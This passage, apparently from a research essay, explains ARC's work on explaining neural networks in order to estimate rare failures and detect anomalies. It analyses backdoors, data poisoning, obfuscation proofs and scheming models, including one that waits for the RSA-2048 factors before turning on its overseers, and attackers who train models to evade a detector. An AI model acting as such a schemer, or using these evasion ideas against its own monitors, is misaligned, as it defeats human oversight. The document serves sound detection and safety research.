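ARC suggests two ways to get a distribution of realistic inputs. The first is to add noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, every possible input has some chance of appearing, but nearly all of them are gibberish. The second is to use the procedure a team of testers follows to invent difficult inputs, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. This procedure turns random choices into inputs, so it defines a distribution. The estimator can then calculate how likely the team is to find a catastrophic input, even if the team never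 finds one.

Matolcsi thinks researchers could usefully try this with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. But he expects it to be very hard to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample looks realistic, and harder still to predict that a model might misbehave on that distribution without being able to name one input that would make it do so. Some triggers may also be too rare for any distribution the adversary can construct.

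Christiano contrasts this plan with the usual approach of optimising performance in training and adjusting things like the architecture and the order of the examples in the hope that the model behaves well elsewhere. ARC wants a loss that directly measures what the model would do in situations that nobody can reproduce in a laboratory. A loss that depends only on behaviour in training would be the same for an honest model and one that acts honest until training ends. Christiano says that ARC's methods should work even if training reliably produces models that do whatever training rewards.

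This all depends on how accurate the estimate is. In the earlier example of three one-in-a-million conditions, G estimates 10⁻¹⁸ by treating them as independent. Suppose training makes each condition ten times rarer, which lowers the estimate to 10⁻²¹, but also changes the network so that the three conditions always occur together. The true probability is then 10⁻⁷, so the estimate has fallen by a factor of 1,000 while the risk has risen by a factor of 100 billion. Training would not necessarily favour such a change, but the estimate would not penalise it.

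The matching sampling principle would not rule this out, because it covers only randomly chosen questions, and here an adversary chooses the distribution and training determines the weights. The adversary will tend to find distributions on which G overestimates the risk, and training against those makes the network less useful. Training will tend to produce weights for which G underestimates the risk, which is more dangerous.

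ARC's defence is to keep updating π throughout training, so that a new link between the three conditions shows up in the estimate as soon as it forms. Winer also warns that breaking a network into simple parts is not enough, since deception would lie in how the parts interact. The estimate has to be built from parts that are both simple and independent of one another. When a reader of *Returning to ARC* asked why a model would not learn to game the explanation instead of the tests, Christiano replied that ARC would analyse its algorithms against such cases, including a scheming model that pursues a low loss for its own purposes. His reply describes the standard the method has to meet, but ARC does not yet have a method to test against it.

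Developers could check some of the results by sampling from distributions held out of training. If training raised the unit's threshold from 4 to 6, the unit should fire at a rate of 0.023 when the mean of x is moved to 4, and a few thousand runs would confirm this. If training only misled the estimator, the measured rate would probably be different. But this check requires inputs on which the failure is common, and nobody knows how to produce them for a model that misbehaves only once it is 2032.

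## Mechanisms that never affect the training loss

G can predict a failure on a new distribution only if π contains the mechanism that causes it. The main objection to ARC's argument is that an explanation of the expected loss can leave out any dormant mechanism, meaning a part of the network that has almost no effect or none at all on its outputs on D.

### A backdoor in the average

Suppose a language model has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one input in a trillion on D. When the trigger is present, the loss is 8 higher than it would otherwise be, which means that the model gives the right answer about a 3,000th of its usual probability. The backdoor then adds

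10⁻¹² × 8 = 8 × 10⁻¹²

to the expected loss. Researchers would check an explanation by comparing G's estimate with an average over sampled inputs. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1, the average over a million samples is typically off by 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. That error is about a hundred million times larger than the backdoor's contribution. An explanation that omitted the backdoor would pass the test, and so would one that made the backdoor a million times more common than it is.

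Taking more samples is not practical. Reducing the error to 8 × 10⁻¹² would take about 1.6 × 10²² runs, and the trigger itself would appear in about 16 billion of them. Training is also unlikely to detect the trigger. If it uses ten billion inputs from D, there is a 99% chance that none of them contains the trigger, in which case gradient descent gets no signal to remove the backdoor.

ARC has considered focusing explanations on potentially catastrophic behaviour instead of on every aspect of a model, but the same problem remains. A catastrophe detector would go off once in a trillion inputs, an explanation without the backdoor would imply that it never goes off, and no sample of practical size could distinguish these two rates. The matching sampling principle doesn't solve this problem either, because the error it permits on an event this rare is larger than the event's probability unless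 ε is less than a millionth. G may then take as long as a trillion runs of the network.

### What the omission does to each task

An anomaly detector can work well without the backdoor in π. If nobody knows the right answer to an input during use, the detector can treat the model's own output as the right answer, as Keenan and colleagues do. Suppose the ordinary mechanisms in π would give the triggered output a probability of 1 in 3,000, for a loss of 8. When the trigger is present, the model gives that output a probability close to 1, so the actual loss is close to 0. The detector flags the output because π does not explain it.

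Leaving the trigger out of π makes an estimate of rare failures unreliable. G makes the estimate before release, with no triggered input to examine, so it returns zero or something close to it. If a billion people then each send the model a thousand requests that resemble D, the trigger will turn up about once, but anyone who knows the trigger can use it whenever they like.

| | π omits the backdoor | π includes the backdoor |
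|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Flags the triggered output | Flags it only if the detector also tries π with parts left out |
| Estimated failure rate on D | About 0 | 10⁻¹² |

Estimating rare failures therefore requires a π that covers whatever the network could do, while anomaly detection is simplest with a π that covers only what the network did on D. A single π can serve both tasks only under something like ARC's strict rule, in which the detector also tries partial explanations. The same applies to eliciting latent knowledge as to anomaly detection, as long as it relies on anomaly verdicts.

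The alarm also depends on how far back through the network π goes. In the vault example, π predicted the camera picture from a single feature, d, which is 1 when the diamond is going to stay. If a trigger makes the network set d to 1 during a theft, π accounts for the picture of a diamond and there is no alarm. To catch this, π has to explain d from earlier activations, and explain those activations from the input.

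Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a backdoor's dormancy can help a detector. Their method randomly changes the model's weights. Some directions of change are "sharp", meaning that they quickly raise the losses on trusted inputs, and others are "flat". A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would disturb the model's normal behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it, so a stealthy backdoor has to rely on flat ones. The random changes are larger in flat directions because the trusted losses constrain the weights less there. The loss on a triggered input therefore changes a lot, but its changes don't track those in the trusted losses.

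They confirmed the prediction about flat directions in a toy model. Across seven attacks on image classifiers and four datasets, their method scored 0.93 on average, and the next best scored 0.83. It also worked on language models whose makers had disguised the backdoor's activations well enough to defeat detectors that rely on them. But the argument about flat directions applies only to mechanisms the network doesn't need on ordinary inputs.

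### Attackers, accidents and schemers

An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by changing the weights directly. If the data was poisoned, whether the backdoor is dormant depends on which data the loss is measured on. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built backdoors into small language models, in many cases by putting the trigger in an eighth of the fine-tuning prompts. If learning the trigger lowers the loss on those prompts by 8, it lowers the average loss by 1, so a full explanation of the loss on that data has to include the backdoor. On clean text, the trigger hardly ever appears and the backdoor is dormant. A developer who explains the whole training run, including the poisoned examples, is therefore much better placed to find the backdoor than a customer who receives only the finished weights and a clean test set.

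A dormant mechanism can also arise by accident, either as a leftover from early in training that the network no longer uses or as a chance response to inputs unlike any in its training. Johnston and colleagues point out that anomaly detection, unlike most backdoor detection, doesn't assume that odd behaviour comes from rare codewords, so it could in principle catch these cases too. For estimating failure rates, a chance response is less of a problem than a planted one. Nothing selected it, so G can treat it as random and be about right on average over many networks. A leftover is harder to deal with because training once selected for its structure.

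ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats scheming as a special kind of backdoor. Unlike a dormant backdoor, though, a scheming model's deliberation runs on every training input, and the model's good answers depend on it. If the model decided to misbehave on one training input in a thousand, and this raised the loss on those inputs by 8, the average loss would rise by 0.008, which is eight times the sampling error from a million inputs. An explanation of the loss therefore has to get the outcome of the deliberation right.

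An explanation of the loss doesn't have to get the model's reasons right, because by the argument about replacing a decision with a constant, one in which the model always decides to behave well gives the same loss. Only the branch in which the model acts against its overseers is dormant, though. The computation that determines when the model would take that branch runs throughout D, and G could use it to predict a betrayal if π included it. With a planted backdoor, there may be nothing on clean data for π to include. But a schemer may be harder than a backdoor for Keenan and colleagues' detector to catch, because changing the weights behind the deliberation would also disturb the ordinary answers.

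### Waiting for the factors of RSA-2048

Christiano's example of a failure that testers can't provoke is a model that behaves well until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, the prime factors of RSA-2048, and then turns on its overseers. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes, but anyone who had them could confirm them with a single multiplication. If computing power keeps growing, someone will eventually find them.

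Testers who understood this model perfectly still couldn't write an input that makes it misbehave. A random 1,024-bit number is one of the two factors with a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁷, and without knowing the factors, nobody can construct a distribution in which they are common. Given a complete π that includes the check for the factors, G would correctly estimate a failure rate of practically zero on every distribution that testers could construct, and training against such a small number would achieve nothing. Once somebody publishes the factors, the probability of failure would be close to 1. So a complete explanation would not be enough for rare-failure estimation to work here.

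If π shows that the model checks for something and that a positive result leads to catastrophe, researchers could instead set the result to "yes" inside the network and use G to estimate what happens next. They would need to do this for a very large number of internal checks, and some of the alarms would be false. For example, a harmless model may have a part that predicts what a hostile AI would do, and changing the network's internal values could make that prediction control the model's own actions. Some checks can never succeed because the puzzle has no solution, so their bad branches do no harm. The approach also assumes that someone can recognise the check, but a model could implement it in a scrambled form.

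An anomaly detector could first catch this mechanism on the day the factors appear. The check then succeeds for the first time, so an explanation in which it always fails no longer accounts for the output. But every copy of the model may receive the factors at about the same time, so the detector would have to stop all of them before they acted.

### More questions and other distributions

ARC's requirement that π should answer many questions makes it harder to omit a mechanism, but not by much if the mechanism is rare enough. Suppose a trigger consists of four words that appear independently, each in one input in a thousand. All four then appear together in one input in a trillion. If a document's opening contains three of them, the fourth follows with a probability of one in a thousand, so the backdoor adds 0.008 to the expected loss for that document. An explanation that omits the backdoor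 would miss this increase. But only about four openings in a billion contain three of the words, so a test on a million random openings would probably include none. Even if it included one, the principle would allow an error of 0.008 when ε = 0.01 and the standard deviation is 1.

Letting an adversary search for dangerous distributions has a similar weakness. If the adversary makes each of the four words appear in one input in ten, the trigger appears in one in 10,000, and ordinary sampling can find it. But the adversary has to know which words to make common, and it is supposed to learn this from changes in G's estimate. With no backdoor in π, the estimate stays at zero whatever the adversary does. The adversary would then have to guess, and there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose four words out of 50,000, too many to try.

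Searching with the network itself can do better. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested this on backdoors that required up to ten particular strings at once. Kaneko collected examples using an existing method that adjusts inputs to make the backdoor's reply more likely, then trained a second model on them to recognise the trigger. With one or two strings, this took no more examples than training on perfectly labelled data, and with three to eight it took about three times as many. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The search also started from the exact wording of the backdoor's reply, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not have.

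### Why finished weights may be unreadable

If questions and searches can't be relied on to expose a mechanism that π omits, a more thorough analysis of the weights may be unable to find it either, because programs can be scrambled. This is Winer's reason for following the training process. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient algorithm that turns a circuit into a scrambled one with the same behaviour. If two circuits of the same size behave identically, no efficient method can tell their scrambled versions apart. Cryptographers can construct such obfuscators from well-studied assumptions, but the constructions are too slow to be practical.

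Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, used these obfuscators to prove a limit on detecting backdoors. They study a game about a class F of functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
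4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender has a full description of the function and can sample from D. This setup resembles anomaly detection during deployment, since the defender judges one input at a time and doesn't have to find the trigger in advance.

The game requires a random trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they disagree. Either function could then be the original or the backdoored version, so the defender could do no better than guess. The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger x*. Otherwise, they could choose an f that already behaves unusually at x* and create f* by removing that behavior.

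If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of F, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For neural networks, d is roughly the number of weights. Take the backdoor from the start of this section, with ε = 10⁻¹². For a network with ten billion weights, d·ε is 0.01, so the defender loses about 1% of the time, give or take the constant. For a network with a trillion weights, d·ε is 1 and the formula may promise nothing better than guessing.

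The defender's winning strategy is to train new functions on samples from the suspect function, and to flag the input if most of them disagree with the suspect function on it. Each new function learns from about 1/(5ε) samples, so the chance that f and f* differ on at least one of those samples is at most 20%. For our backdoor, each new function needs 200 billion samples, and the exact learning algorithm takes exponential time.

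ARC doubts that this would work against scheming. A scheming model decides when to act by careful reasoning, so its trigger is not random. New models trained similarly might also become schemers for the same reasons, and the vote would then give the wrong result.

When the defender's computing time is limited, whether a defence exists depends on F. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in F from random examples, an efficient defence exists, because the defender can use that algorithm in the vote. But if F contains all circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, assuming that obfuscators and one-way functions exist. (A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse.) In their proof, the attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, changes its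 value on a single input, the trigger, and scrambles the resulting circuit with an obfuscator.

This also limits anomaly detection, because the defender can't tell that anything is wrong even with both the triggered input and the complete circuit. This is a worst case, and ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise. But trained networks are already hard for researchers to understand, so ARC treats a less formal kind of obfuscation as a real possibility. Someone with the secret key could easily detect the change, and developers may have something comparable to the key because they can observe the whole training process.

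### A defence that looks at the mechanism

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that doesn't involve learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines which one it reads next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf k steps deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them.

Suppose that x* reaches a leaf a steps deep in the original tree and one b steps deep in the backdoored tree. Any input that matches x* on all the bits along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least a 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ share of inputs. This share can't exceed ε, so for ε = 10⁻¹², a + b must be at least 40. But x* is random, and in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in 1,000 goes 20 or more steps deep. So b is nearly always more than 20, and the defender can detect the backdoor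 by running the tree once on x*, without any samples, and flagging x* if it goes 20 or more steps deep.

Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic because it evaluates an output by how the function computed it. The step count also gives an estimate of probability, since a random input takes a given 20-step path about once in a million times. So for decision trees, the step count can both identify an anomaly and show how rare it is.

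The idea is harder to extend to circuits of logic gates. Thomas Read found a counterexample to the method of flagging an input if it gives some gate an unlikely combination of values. His two formulas, one of which has a backdoor, take 40 input bits and disagree on a single input out of about a trillion. Yet every gate in the backdoored formula receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so the method would miss that input. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is true for only one input in about 550 billion. A defence might therefore have to rewrite the formula before looking for unlikely values. Christiano and colleagues suggest this but have no general method for it.

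### What a record of training would contain

ARC would address obfuscation by building π during training, as in the "train and explain" version of its principle. In ARC's overview, Winer expects this to cover even facts that people don't know. Suppose a model has learned that a refrigerant works well but destroys the ozone layer, and people don't know about the damage. If the model were about to recommend it, G could still predict the harm. Winer says it is "very loosely correct" to think of this as training a second model that is inherently honest.

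This looks most promising for backdoors that come from poisoned data. Kaneko proved that if the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, then poisoning can install the rule only if an efficient algorithm can learn it. A training procedure that turns labelled examples into a working backdoor is itself a way to learn the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure.

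Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's models with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.93. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both scored about 0.5, even though the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which someone with only the finished weights usually lacks. The algorithm that builds π would have access to the trigger examples because it follows the training data, but nobody would have marked them as poisoned.

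Even a crude comparison of the weights before and after fine-tuning can reveal part of a backdoor's trigger. Khilar measured how strongly the change in the weights acted on each of about 50,000 tokens, then compared the results with those for several harmless fine-tunes of the same base model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the token that stood out most was part of the trigger, such as "ledger" in "Quartz ledger:". The method doesn't run the suspect model, so it doesn't matter how rare the trigger is in ordinary text.

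But this correlation doesn't explain how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the weights the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. An attacker who knew the measure could also train the model to keep it low. Doing this reduced the method's success to zero without weakening the backdoor. The largest of these models had about half a billion parameters.

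Some backdoors are in place before training starts. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant one that no efficient test of the weights can detect. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that their method covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a stronger result for a class of deep networks. These networks begin with a fixed layer of random weights that compresses its input into fewer numbers, and their later layers roughly preserve distances. A dishonest trainer can generate the random layer together with a secret, then carry out the rest of training normally. Anyone who has the secret can change any input substantially while hardly changing the output.

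The honest and the backdoored weights have probability distributions that differ by only about √(m/n). If n is 10,000 times m, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, even a test with unlimited computing power would tell them apart correctly only about 50.5% of the time. A better explanation of the weights wouldn't help, because honest networks of this kind also map some pairs of very different inputs to nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find such pairs efficiently without the secret. The dishonest trainer therefore differs from an honest one in knowing the secret, rather than in having added a mechanism to the network.

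A record of training that began with the first update would show nothing unusual, because training never changes the random layer. Developers can rule out this attack by generating the random numbers themselves, but a customer who buys the finished network can't.

A scheming model may not need any weights devoted to its trigger. Each time it reads an input, it could work out that the factors of RSA-2048 would be a good signal to wait for. That would take knowledge of cryptography and an ability to plan, both of which also help it predict ordinary text. A full record of training would contain the knowledge, the ability and whatever gave the model its goal. G would then have to deduce the plan from them.
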